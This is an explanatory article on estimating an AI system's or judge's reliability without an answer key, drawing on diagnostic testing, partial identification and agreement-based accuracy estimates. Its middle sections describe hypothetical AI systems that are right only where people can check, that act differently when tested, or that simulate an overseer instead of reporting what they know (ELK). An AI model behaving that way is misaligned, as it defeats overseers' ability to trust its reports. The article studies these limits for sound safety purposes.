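# What must be assumed to estimate reliability without ground truth

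## Judging accuracy without an answer key

Estimating reliability without ground truth means working out how often a system's answers are true when nobody has the correct answers to compare them with. The problem arises when people rely on judgments they cannot check, such as the result of a laboratory test for a disease with no definitive diagnosis, or an AI model's answers to questions its users could not answer themselves.

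Some tasks come with an answer key. If a model writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a program called a proof checker can check it line by line, and the verdict does not depend on who or what wrote the proof. But the soundness of a research plan may become clear only after years of work, and perhaps not even then, since a good plan can fail through bad luck. In the meantime there are only the opinions of reviewers, who may overlook the same problems as the plan's author. There is also no answer key for whether a model, asked what it knows about a subject, reports all of it, because the correct answer is a fact about the inside of the model and the person asking sees only the report.

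When a task has no answer key, a common approach is to use an AI judge, a language model that grades or labels another model's output. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* that this mostly moves the problem, because the judge's verdicts have no answer key either, and a second judge added to check the first has the same problem.

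### The basic terms

Ground truth means the correct answers, known independently of the system under assessment. Work on AI judges often substitutes human verdicts for it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) defines a system's true accuracy as its accuracy as judged by human raters, and assumes that the raters agree or that some rule settles their disagreements. This convention is workable where people are good at the task, but less reliable elsewhere. For example, on MT-Bench, a benchmark in which judges compare two models' outputs, Corrada-Emmanuel gives an agreement rate of 80% across more than 5,000 human judgments.

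Reliability here means the rate at which a system's answers are true. Many researchers use the word to mean that a measurement tends to give the same result when repeated, and some of the papers below use it that way in their titles.

The remaining terms come from medical testing. Prevalence is the share of items whose true label is positive, where "positive" means whatever the test is looking for. When a judge hunts for mistakes, a positive item is a wrong answer. Sensitivity is the chance that the judge flags a truly positive item, and specificity is the chance that it passes a truly negative one. An invented example with 100 answers shows how they fit together:

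| | Answer is in fact wrong | Answer is in fact right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags it | 12 | 7 | 19 |
| Judge passes it | 18 | 63 | 81 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The prevalence of wrong answers is 30%, so the system's reliability is 70%. The judge flags 12 of the 30 wrong answers (a sensitivity of 40%) and passes 63 of the 70 right ones (a specificity of 90%). Someone who takes the judge's 81% pass rate as the system's reliability will overestimate it. A judge prone to false alarms would cause an underestimate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* explains that the raw pass rate of an imperfect judge is a biased estimate of accuracy. Without ground truth, the only known figures in the table are the right-hand totals of 19 answers flagged and 81 passed.

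### Medicine had the problem first

Doctors have long worked with tests that have no gold standard, meaning no perfect test to compare them with. Latent tuberculosis has none, according to *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests*, and malaria tests are normally compared with an expert's microscope reading, though the expert's own accuracy is usually unknown.

*Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Value* credits the statistician Jacob Yerushalmy with introducing the first two terms in its title. In *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis* (1947), Yerushalmy wanted to know which of four kinds of chest X-ray film best identified people with signs of tuberculosis. Comparing the films required knowing who had such signs, and the only way to find out was to read one of the films, which the paper calls "a vicious circle". Five specialists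 read the films of the entire population of a veterans' institution. On the large celluloid film, the usual standard, one reader called 56 of 1,256 films positive and another called 100 positive. The readers reread the celluloid films two or three months later. On the first reading, one of them had missed 22% of the films that the same reader called positive on the second.

Yerushalmy's first remedy was to take a majority vote, counting as positive the 61 people whose celluloid film at least three of the five readers had marked. Each of the other three kinds of film missed 10% of them. Yerushalmy reasoned that because the specialists had read the films independently, several of them would seldom make the same mistake on the same film. But independent reading doesn't rule out shared mistakes. Yerushalmy notes that an artefact can put a distinct shadow on a healthy person's film. Five careful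 readers could all mistake that shadow for disease, even if they never spoke to each other.

### Repeatability, agreement and accuracy

The X-ray study involved three quantities that people often confuse. Repeatability is how often one judge gives the same verdict on the same item twice. Agreement is how often two judges give the same verdict on the same item. Accuracy is how often a verdict is true. Only accuracy requires ground truth to measure, so it is tempting to use the other two in its place.

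Repeatability is the weakest substitute, and AI judges are highly repeatable. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how well judges reproduced their own verdicts across repeated runs, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On JudgeBench, another benchmark for AI judges, Qwen 3 8B scored 0.979 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.978. When the researchers swapped the order of the two candidate answers, Qwen's verdict changed on 36.7% of items and Gemini's on 2.0%. The order has no bearing on which answer is better, so whenever a verdict changed, at least one of the two verdicts was wrong. Qwen had this fault far more often than Gemini, but their repeatability scores were nearly identical.

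The more consistent of two judges can be the less accurate one. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small open models rated each response three times. LLaMA-3-8B gave identical ratings 97.3% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 92.3%, yet LLaMA's ratings matched human ratings less well. On mathematics, the correlation with human ratings was 0.026 for LLaMA, which is practically zero, and 0.506 for Qwen. Both models are weak judges by current standards, so these figures don't show how good the best judges are.

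Some of the steadiness also comes from the graders' settings. In an audit of AI essay graders, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) traced between 38% and 100% of the variation across repeat runs to temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Turning the temperature to zero therefore makes a grader look more consistent, but it barely changed how harsh or lenient the graders were. The average score moved by no more than 9 points in 1,000 for all 11. In the paper's words, "replication sharpens a biased estimate," meaning that averaging many runs of a grader that is too harsh or too lenient makes its score more precise without correcting the error.

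Agreement between different judges has no fixed relation to their accuracy, even though the judges need not share the same quirks. Suppose two judges give yes-or-no verdicts on 100 answers and agree on 95, where both are wrong on 75 and right on 20. Of the five where they differ, judge A is right on three and judge B on two. Judge A is then right on 23 answers and judge B on 22, fewer than the 50 expected from tossing a coin. This could happen if both judges accept any answer that reads fluently and most of the answers are fluent and false. If both judges were instead right on the 75 and wrong on the 20, they would be right 78% and 77% of the time, with the same 95% agreement.

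High agreement between two tests does not establish that either is accurate. *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), written by the FDA, the US drug and device regulator, for companies seeking approval, gives an example in which two tests agree on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%, but are both wrong on 7 of the 211. Under the guidance, a company that compares its test with anything less than a reference standard, the best available method for establishing who has the condition, should report "agreement" rather than sensitivity and specificity. The guidance also shows that agreement changes with prevalence. If 7% of patients have the condition instead of 23.2%, overall agreement between the same two tests rises to 97.5%, although neither test has improved. Likewise, if two AI judges agree more often on easy, mostly correct answers than on hard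 ones, their overall agreement will tend to be higher on a batch with more easy answers, whatever their skill.

Large panels of AI judges can also be unanimously wrong in practice. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) had 14 AI validators check labels that other models had produced. The validators unanimously accepted about 58% of the valid labels, but they also unanimously accepted 26% of the invalid ones and unanimously rejected only 2% of them. A user without ground truth would have had no reason to recheck the invalid labels that all 14 accepted.

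Judges can all be wrong together when they rely on the same cue. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested whether judges keep their verdict when an edit leaves the relevant quality of a text alone, and change it when a small edit alters that quality. Judges that were good at holding steady scored 0.945 for steadiness but 0.319 for responding to real changes. The paper also found that predictors using only surface form could reproduce between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. So even agreement between models and people may come partly from a shared response to features such as length and formatting.

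### Identification, and why more data may not help

It is natural to suppose that enough verdicts would settle the matter. Econometricians, who often have to estimate things that nobody can observe, divide the difficulty in two. Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, describes the study of identification as asking what a researcher could conclude from a sample of unlimited size, and statistical inference as asking for the generally weaker conclusions that a finite sample allows. For Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, inference is about "how" to learn from data and identification about "what" one can learn from it. (The word has other uses. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, counts over two dozen terms for identification in econometrics.)

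The judge in the table above flagged 19 of 100 answers. If those answers are a random sample, the judge's long-run flag rate is uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way. More data shrinks this sampling error, to below 1 point with 10,000 answers and to zero with unlimited answers. But even a flag rate known to be exactly 19% would fit at least two different systems. In the table's system, 30% of answers are wrong and the judge misses most of them. In the other, 10% are wrong and the judge catches all of them but also flags a tenth of the right answers, which gives 10 correct flags and 9 false ones per 100 answers. These two hypotheses are observationally equivalent, meaning they predict exactly the same data.

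The identified set contains every value of the unknown quantity that fits both the data and the assumptions made. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, describes the recommended procedure, which is to work out this set from the data alone, then add assumptions one at a time and report how much each one narrows it. An assumption that narrows the set is an identifying assumption. Sometimes the set shrinks to a single point, but often it stays an interval. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that with no restriction on AI judges' errors, the prevalence could be anything from 0 to 100%, no matter how many models one queries or how often.

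Manski and Molinari (2020) applied this procedure in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* to bound the share of people in Illinois who had caught the virus by April 6, 2020. About one person in 200 had taken a test. With no assumption about everybody else, the interval of possible infection rates was more than 99.5 percentage points wide. They then added three assumptions that seemed credible at the time. They treated positive results as correct, because they almost always were. They assumed that between 10% and 40% of the people who tested negative were infected. And since doctors mostly tested people with symptoms or a known exposure, they assumed that infection was no more common among the untested than among the tested. This last assumption narrows the interval the most, because it allows the upper bound on the infection rate among the few people tested to serve as an upper bound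 for the whole state.

The estimated infection rate was an interval from 0.1% to 51.7%. This wide interval reflected what was known at the time, and a state ten times larger with the same testing rules and proportionally the same results would have had the same interval. Manski and Molinari observe that if officials had tested people at random, it would have been credible to assume that the tested and the untested had equal infection rates, and the interval would have been far narrower. Narrowing the interval takes a different kind of data or a better-founded assumption. FDA guidance for test makers likewise states that enrolling more subjects does nothing to reduce bias.

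### Three families of assumption

The assumptions that can narrow the set for an AI system fall into three broad families, according to what they are about.

One family of assumptions concerns how judges' errors are related. The classic assumption is conditional independence, which means that once the true label is known, one judge's error doesn't change the probability that another judge errs. If that holds, agreement between judges is informative, because judges who err independently will rarely make the same mistakes. Yerushalmy's vote relied on something close to it. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) explains that the assumption often fails in medicine, because a severe infection is easier for every test to detect and tests with the same underlying mechanism tend to fail together. Chen and colleagues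 don't assume it for language models, because these share training text, benchmarks and alignment methods. A mistake that two or more judges make on the same item in the same direction is a shared error, and only an outside source of truth can show how common such errors are.

Another family of assumptions concerns what the answerers believe and want. A scheme can pay people, or reward a model in training, so that a truthful answer earns the most. This works only if the answerer wants the reward and has the right beliefs about how others will answer. An answerer with a stronger reason to lie than the payment gives to be honest will lie, and the pattern of payments will not reveal it. The X-ray study needs no such assumptions, because a film has no interests. They become unavoidable when the system being assessed might be deceptive.

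The remaining family requires trusting some component in advance, such as a set of expert-verified labels, a judge whose error rates have been measured on such labels, or a referee whose rulings everyone accepts. Even partial trust helps. Suppose there is good reason to believe that the judge in the table catches at least 40% of wrong answers and passes at least 90% of right ones. If it flags 19% of answers, a bound derived by Chen and colleagues implies that between 10% and 47.5% of all the answers are wrong, however the judge's errors arise. But the trust must be justified, and error rates measured on questions that people can check may not carry over to questions that they cannot.

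The choice among such assumptions can matter more than the data. The FDA warns that several statistical models of a test's accuracy can fit the same results equally well and give very different estimates, and it recommends reporting the whole range. Molinari recalls a 1950 warning from the economists Tjalling Koopmans and Olav Reiersøl against choosing a model because it makes the quantity of interest identifiable. It would be the same mistake to assume that two AI judges err independently just because the formula requires it.

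## Why behaviour alone cannot settle whether a system is right

Suppose an AI system answers 1,000 yes/no questions, 700 with yes and 300 with no, and nobody has the answer key. The transcript is complete, so there is no sampling error. At least four very different systems could have produced it.

| The system | True answers to the questions | Answers it got right |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 700 yes, 300 no | 1,000 |
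| Always wrong | 300 yes, 700 no | 0 |
| Answers unrelated to the truth | 500 yes, 500 no | 500 |
| Right only where people can check | 460 yes, 540 no | 400 |

The third system answers yes to 70% of the questions regardless of the truth. If the true answers split evenly, it gets 350 yeses and 150 noes right. Suppose people can check 400 of the questions. The fourth system gets all of those right (280 yes, 120 no) and the other 600 wrong.

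Suppose a system answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions. There are 2^1,000 possible answer keys, and the transcript is compatible with all of them, because it records what the system answered and doesn't constrain which answers are correct. For any number from 0 to 1,000, some key makes exactly that many answers right. The identified set for the system's reliability, meaning the range of values consistent with the transcript, therefore runs from 0 to 100%.

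The always-wrong system seems absurd, since missing every question takes as much knowledge as getting every one right. That is a good reason to dismiss the system, but it relies on knowledge of how such systems arise, which the transcript doesn't contain.

A little outside information narrows the range. If we know that only 300 of the questions have yes as their true answer, the system must have got at least 400 wrong, because it said yes 700 times. If 700 of the true answers are yes, the system's total matches, but this guarantees only 400 right answers. The system could have said yes to all 300 questions whose answer is no, and no to 300 of the 700 whose answer is yes.

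The fourth system differs from the always-right system only on questions that nobody can check. Somebody who checks all 400 checkable answers will therefore find no errors from either system, and another thousand checkable questions would reveal none either. The fourth system could behave this way without lying. It may have learned from sources that are right about the things people can check and wrong about the rest, or it may respond differently when there are signs that somebody is testing it.

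### Asking more models

An obvious remedy is to put the same questions to several models and look at how they vote. Suppose three models answer the 1,000 questions. All three say yes to 600 of them, two say yes to 100, one says yes to 50, and none says yes to the remaining 250. The unknown quantity is now the prevalence of true yeses. (If each question asks whether some other system's answer is correct, the prevalence is that system's reliability.)

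Chen and colleagues treat such votes as a mixture of two groups of questions. Let θ be the prevalence, and let u stand for any pattern of votes. Then

p(u) = θ · q₁(u) + (1 − θ) · q₀(u)

where p(u) is how often the pattern occurs overall, q₁(u) is how often it occurs among questions whose true answer is yes, and q₀(u) is how often it occurs among the others. The votes reveal p. They don't reveal θ, q₁ or q₀, because sorting the questions into the two groups would take the answer key.

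The proof that θ could be anything takes one line. Let q₁ and q₀ both equal p. The right-hand side becomes θp + (1 − θ)p, which equals p for every θ from 0 to 1. Here is the same trick with the votes above, once for a prevalence of 20% and once for 90%:

| Yes votes | Questions observed | If 20% are true yeses: yes / no | If 90% are true yeses: yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 600 | 120 / 480 | 540 / 60 |
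| 2 | 100 | 20 / 80 | 90 / 10 |
| 1 | 50 | 10 / 40 | 45 / 5 |
| 0 | 250 | 50 / 200 | 225 / 25 |

The panel in this construction is useless because its votes are unrelated to the truth. Few people would believe that of three good models, but the votes alone can't rule it out, and neither could a full record of which model gave which answer to which wording of the question. Chen and colleagues don't claim that the result is mathematically new, since it is a known fact about mixtures. They value it as a discipline for people who use panels of models as measuring instruments.

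Chen and colleagues consider three plausible assumptions that might exclude the useless panel, but none of them narrows the range at all. The mildest is that questions whose true answer is yes get at least as many yes votes, on average, as the others. The other two are stronger versions of it. One requires a true yes to be at least as likely as a true no to reach any given number of yes votes. The other requires that the ratio of q₁ to q₀ never fall as the number of yes votes rises. All three allow the votes to be the same for both kinds of question, as they are with a useless panel.

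Assuming a margin would narrow the range of possible prevalences. The three models cast 2.05 yes votes per question on average. Suppose true yeses average at least half a vote more than this and true noes at least half a vote less. By the algebra that Chen and colleagues use for repeated queries to one model, the prevalence then lies between 34% and 80%. With a margin of a tenth of a vote, the range is about 10% to 95%, and as the margin approaches zero, the range approaches 0 to 100%. The range therefore depends on the size of the margin, which can't be determined from the votes. Chen and colleagues advise against relying on such a margin without independent evidence for it.

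They also prove a theorem about confidence sets, the ranges that statisticians report around an estimate. Suppose a procedure turns a sample of votes into a range of prevalences that contains the true prevalence at least 95% of the time, whatever the facts are. If the possible facts include a useless panel at every prevalence, the range must cover at least 95 of the 100 percentage points on average. If the procedure always reports an unbroken interval, it must report the whole interval from 0 to 100% at least 90% of the time.

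When the panel is useless, the votes look the same whether the prevalence is 5% or 95%, so a procedure guaranteed to cover the true prevalence in either case must include each value in its interval nearly always. The theorem applies even if the panel is excellent, because a useless panel could have produced the same votes. Anyone who reports a narrow interval from votes alone has therefore made an assumption, even if they don't state it.

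### The direct translator and the human simulator

Training could produce something like the fourth system in the first table without anybody intending it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains how. The problem in its title, ELK for short, is how to train a model to report the information it has, including information about things its overseers can't see.

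In one example, an AI operates the many moving parts of an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. One component, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show if the AI carries out a given plan, and people judge whether the forecast video looks good. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and a few of those would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera while the video still looked fine. Yet the predictor could hardly forecast that video correctly unless something inside it represented the tampering. The designers therefore add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

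People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer, such as when a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. Two kinds of reporter would score equally well on these cases. A direct translator puts the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. The person is right in every training case, so the two reporters give identical answers. When a plan is clever enough to fool a person watching the video, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe.

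The problem is worse if people make mistakes in the training answers. The simulator copies those mistakes and therefore scores better than the translator, so training will tend to select the simulator.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives an example closer to everyday practice. A model learns to tell correct code from incorrect code using a human engineer's labels, all of which are right. It may learn to predict whether code is correct, or to predict what the engineer would say. Both policies are perfect in training, but they give different answers on code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

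Christiano and colleagues look for a remedy through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a possible situation where the method would still produce a bad reporter. One plausible situation is enough to reject the method, even if it would rarely occur.

The builder first tries to find training examples that a human simulator would get wrong. For instance, one person could operate the vault, try to fool a second person who is watching, and then supply the correct answers. If the operator exploits one of a hundred software flaws that a person could think of, and the watcher overlooks it, a simulator of that watcher will answer wrongly. But a simulator of an unusually thorough watcher, who checks for all hundred flaws, will answer correctly, so these examples don't rule out every human simulator.

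The builder can next give people AI assistants to help them understand more and label harder cases. The breaker responds with a system that simulates the assisted person. This system will fail on tampering that relies on facts even assisted people haven't discovered. Such facts may exist, because training a network can be a more efficient way to find some regularities than anything resembling science. Finally, the builder can have people adopt whatever model of the world predicts the videos best. But that model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", in which case people can't use it to label anything. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement, identifies this mapping between an AI's model of the world and a person's as the core difficulty.

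In January and February 2022 the organisation held a contest for better ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, as it recounts in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. A prize meant that a proposal had got past every counterexample published so far. The judges then found new ones. Some of the submissions, with and without prizes, went as follows:

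| Proposed fix | Why it might work | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward reporters whose answers vary more | Two situations can look the same on camera and differ in fact, and only a translator would tell them apart | The reporter picks at random among the stories that fit the video |
| Reward answers that help a second AI with some task | True answers carry useful information | The reporter encodes the information in answers that people can't check |
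| Penalise sudden changes of answer | A simulator's answer flips at the moment when tampering becomes invisible | The predictor's internal state may not change smoothly either, for instance if it consists of sentences and a "not" appears in one |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | An honest reporter may need only small changes to stay honest | The predictor may acquire a completely new way of modelling the world, and a simulator may be the easiest thing to add for it |
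| Train many reporters and keep those that agree | Honest reporters would agree with each other | Simulators can agree too, and the group may contain no translator |

The last row matters most for measuring reliability by agreement. Selecting for agreement helps only if some of the reporters are honest to begin with, and if training favours simulators, the selection will probably favour them too.

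These counterexamples are all thought experiments. They describe ways training could go wrong, and constructing them didn't require observing a human simulator in a real network. Christiano and colleagues were fairly hopeful. They saw little reason yet to think the obstacle insurmountable, and Christiano put the chance of a solution that works even in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

Friedl and colleagues have since proved that one large class of methods can't come with a guarantee. They define an honest answer as the one the agent considers most probable, and show that for a sufficiently capable and well-informed agent, the honest answers are exactly the true ones. This suggests training for honesty by rewarding true answers, but the reward can only reflect the evaluator's best guess at the truth. Two theorems follow from this limitation.

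In the first case, the evaluator makes mistakes during training that follow a pattern an agent can learn. Every agent that performs optimally under all conditions is then a so-called evaluation simulator, meaning a human simulator whose evaluator need not be human. In the second case, the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Any training method that doesn't distinguish between agents that do equally well in training may then produce the evaluation simulator.

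### Does the simplest hypothesis win?

When several hypotheses fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. "Always right" is a shorter description of a system than "right on these 400 questions and wrong on those 600", so perhaps simplicity can settle whether the system is right even though the transcript can't.

Preferring simpler hypotheses does little to separate "always right" from "always wrong", because the two differ by little more than a "not". *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes the same difficulty in inferring what people want from what they do. People pursue their aims imperfectly, so an observer has to infer both a reward function and a planner. The reward function scores actions by how much the person wants to take them in each situation. The planner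 turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves in its first theorem that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Someone who goes to the dentist twice a year may want healthy teeth and plan sensibly, or want rotten teeth and choose actions that defeat that aim. Even perfect knowledge of the behaviour therefore can't rule out any account of what the person wants.

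Adding a preference for simplicity, measured as the length of the shortest program that outputs the explanation, does not rule out absurd explanations, because some of them are among the shortest. The person may want nothing and have a planner that produces exactly the observed behaviour regardless. Or the person may want, at each moment, to do exactly what they are doing. Every sensible explanation also has an opposite, in which the person wants the reverse of everything and the planner pursues the reverse of what the person wants. The opposite is about the same length because two negations add very little to a program.

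The argument also applies to reliability if we replace the reward function with the answer key, and the planner with the process that turns true answers into the system's answers. The system could be getting everything right under a key K, or everything wrong under K with every answer reversed. Both hypotheses fit the same transcript and are about equally simple. The explanation that the agent wants nothing corresponds to a system that outputs the same 700 yeses and 300 noes whatever the truth is.

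Armstrong and Mindermann's result depends on the programming language used to measure program length. They acknowledge that it is false in a contrived language, so it holds only for languages that are "reasonable" in a sense they can't fully define. Their further claim, that the explanation people would endorse is more complex than the absurd ones, is a conjecture supported by informal evidence, such as how hard it is to specify a human bias exactly. But a sensible explanation could be very long and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. The argument may also prove too much, since a "law of nature" that listed every event in history would fit all the data, and physicists don't conclude that simplicity is useless to them.

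The essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, which defends the paper, explains why theories that observation cannot tell apart are less of a problem in physics. No observation could favour general relativity over a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts, but this makes no practical difference because both theories give the same predictions. Two accounts of somebody's preferences can also predict the same behaviour, but an AI that tried to satisfy those preferences would do very different things depending on which account it used. Reliability is similar. The four systems in the first table produced the same transcript, but a person who acts on the answers will do well with one of them and badly with another.

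Preferring simpler explanations is more likely to help rule out the human simulator. The translator and the simulator give the same answers in training but different answers later, so choosing between them is closer to ordinary scientific prediction. If training tends to produce simple reporters, and the translator is simpler than the simulator, then training will tend to produce the translator.

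Christiano and colleagues considered strengthening that tendency with a penalty for complexity. The translator seems to have the advantage, because it only has to locate certain human concepts inside the predictor, whereas the simulator needs an entire model of how people reason about the world. But the human model has a fixed size, and the predictor can keep growing. Counting the people in a room is fairly easy if the predictor represents the room as solid objects. It takes more translation if the predictor works with molecules, and still more if it works with atoms or fields. Past some point the translator becomes more complex than the simulator, and the penalty then favours the simulator.

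The paper concedes that the physics example isn't very realistic, but its implication is still uncomfortable. A preference for simplicity could favour honest reporting in a weaker system but not in a stronger one, even if both answered every checkable question correctly.

A penalty on computing time fares better. The predictor has already done most of the computation needed to infer what happened, and a translator can reuse it, but a simulator has to compute an answer from the human model for each question. Christiano and colleagues found situations in which this advantage would be too small, but they left the idea open because they couldn't rule out that a well-chosen training set would make it decisive.

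### How far the impossibility results reach

These impossibility results are limited in scope. The proposition about panels applies when the models' errors are unrestricted, and trusted labels from outside are enough to restore bounds. The ELK theorem for an evaluator who is always right in training shows that training may produce an evaluation simulator, but not how likely this is. It applies only to methods that don't favour any agent over others that do equally well in training, so it may not apply to methods that inspect a model's internal workings or that happen to favour honest agents for some other reason. The results still establish that answers alone can't guarantee accuracy on questions nobody can check.

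Behaviour can still prove that a system is unreliable. Suppose a second system answers the same 1,000 questions and says yes to 300, where the first said yes to 700. The two systems disagree on at least 400 questions, so they have made at least 400 errors between them and can't both be 90% accurate. Chen and colleagues' method includes a similar check. If no prevalence fits both the votes and the error rates claimed for the models, the claimed rates are wrong.

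Behaviour also changes what it is reasonable to believe about a system. An overseer might start out thinking there is a 50% chance that a system is always right, a 40% chance that it is careless and gets a third of all questions wrong, and a 10% chance that it is right only where people can check. The overseer then checks 20 answers and finds them all correct. A careless system would get all 20 right only about once in 3,300 attempts, so the overseer can nearly rule out carelessness, and the chance that the system is always right rises from 50% to 83%.

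That is progress, but further checks will add almost nothing. The two remaining hypotheses predict the same result for every check, so the odds between them stay at five to one, which was the overseer's initial opinion. Someone who had started at one to one would also stay there.

No starting opinion is neutral. Even treating all 2^1,000 possible answer keys as equally likely assumes that the system does no better than a coin. It implies a 95% chance that between 469 and 531 of the answers are right. It also implies that a perfect score on the 400 checkable questions is no evidence about the other 600, which is a stranger belief than ordinary trust in a good track record.

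Every science depends on assumptions that its data can't prove. No number of past observations guarantees that the next one will follow the same law, and the economists who bounded the infection rate in Illinois also needed assumptions. So needing an assumption is not in itself a reason to distrust an AI system. But a wrong assumption may be harder to discover here than elsewhere. When engineers rely on a mistaken physical theory, a measurement eventually contradicts it. A human simulator makes mistakes on the questions where people would make them too, so the people who trained it will keep seeing the answers they expect.

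## Independent errors: how agreement can reveal accuracy

Votes alone couldn't rule out the useless panel, whose members usually agreed even though their votes were unrelated to the truth. We can rule it out if we assume that judges err independently, because useless judges would then agree no more often than chance predicts. Under the same assumption, we can calculate the accuracy of each of three judges from their agreement rates.

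### Three agreement rates, three error rates

Suppose three judges answer the same yes-or-no questions with error rates e₁, e₂ and e₃, and that their errors are independent. Judges 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

a₁₂ = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) + e₁e₂

Doubling this and subtracting 1 turns it into a product:

2a₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

The quantity 1 − 2e is a judge's accuracy minus its error rate. Call it the judge's edge. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a coin and −1 for a judge that is always wrong. Judges with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% have edges of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, which produce these agreement rates:

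| Judges | Product of their edges | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 74% |
| 1 and 3 | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 66% |
| 2 and 3 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 62% |

Someone without an answer key sees only the last column, but can recover the three products from it. Multiplying the two products that involve judge 1 and dividing by the third gives 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. The other judges' edges cancel, so 0.64 is the square of judge 1's edge. That edge is 0.8, which means an accuracy of 90%. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives edges of 0.6 and 0.4 for the other two judges, which mean accuracies of 80% and 70%. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, 2014) solves the same three equations. Two judges would not have been enough, because an agreement rate of 74% also fits accuracies of 98% and 75%.

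But 0.64 also has a negative square root, −0.8. If that is judge 1's edge, the other judges' edges are −0.6 and −0.4, and the three accuracies are 10%, 20% and 30%. These three bad judges agree with each other exactly as often as the three good ones. For example, judges 1 and 2 are both right on 2% of questions and both wrong on 72%, so they still agree on 74%.

Choosing between the two solutions requires a second assumption, that most of the judges beat chance. In this example, it would be enough to know that any one of them does, because all three edges must have the same sign. If one judge were worse than chance and the others better, it would agree with each of them less than half the time. The agreement rates would then split the judges into two groups without showing which group beats chance, but under the second assumption it must be the larger one. Platanios and his co-authors require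 every judge to beat chance and consider this very reasonable. The assumption usually is reasonable, but it can fail on questions that tend to mislead.

The method also needs judges who beat chance by a fair amount. Two judges who are each 55% accurate agree on 50.5% of questions, while two random guessers agree on 50%. In a sample of 1,000 questions, the agreement rate is uncertain by about 3 percentage points either way, which is too much to distinguish these judges from random guessers. A formula that divides by the product of their edges over chance could therefore return almost any value.

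### When judges make two kinds of error

A single error rate does not distinguish between missing a wrong answer and flagging a right one. Suppose half of all answers are wrong, and each judge misses 40% of the wrong ones but passes every right one. Each judge's error rate is then 20%. If two judges err independently on the wrong answers, both miss 16% of those, or 8% of all answers. Multiplying their overall error rates would give 4%. Three such judges agree pairwise 76% of the time, so the formula gives an accuracy of 86%, when their true accuracy is 80%.

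In *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2023) calls Platanios and his co-authors' formula incorrect for this reason. That is a little harsh, since the formula is correct when errors are independent across all questions taken together. But the usual assumption, conditional independence, only requires errors to be independent among questions with the same true label. Using that assumption properly means estimating each judge's sensitivity and specificity separately.

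Estimating more unknowns requires more observations, and *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) compares the number of each. Each judge has two error rates, and the prevalence is one more unknown, so three judges give seven unknowns. Three judges can produce eight patterns of yes and no, but the frequencies of these patterns must add up to 100%, so only seven can vary freely.

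| Judges | Unknowns | Free frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |

Three judges are therefore the minimum for one population. Having enough frequencies doesn't guarantee a unique solution, because the equations also have a mirror-image solution in which the two kinds of item are swapped. If the judges can't tell the two kinds apart, the equations can't determine their accuracy.

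Walter and Irwig apply the three-judge version to the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three experienced readers looked for thickening of the lung lining. The estimated prevalence was 5.4%, and the readers' estimated sensitivities were 76%, 64% and 75%. Treating the majority verdict as the truth would have raised the sensitivity estimates to 86%, 75% and 84%, because a man whose condition most readers miss then counts as healthy. The sensitivity estimates are rough, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points, because only about 90 of the men had the condition.

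Reader 2 appears the least accurate. Walter and Irwig point out that this reader may be less accurate or may use different criteria, but that the results also fit readers 1 and 3 making the same mistakes, which would make those two look better and reader 2 look worse. The data can't distinguish these explanations, because all seven frequencies are needed to estimate the seven unknowns.

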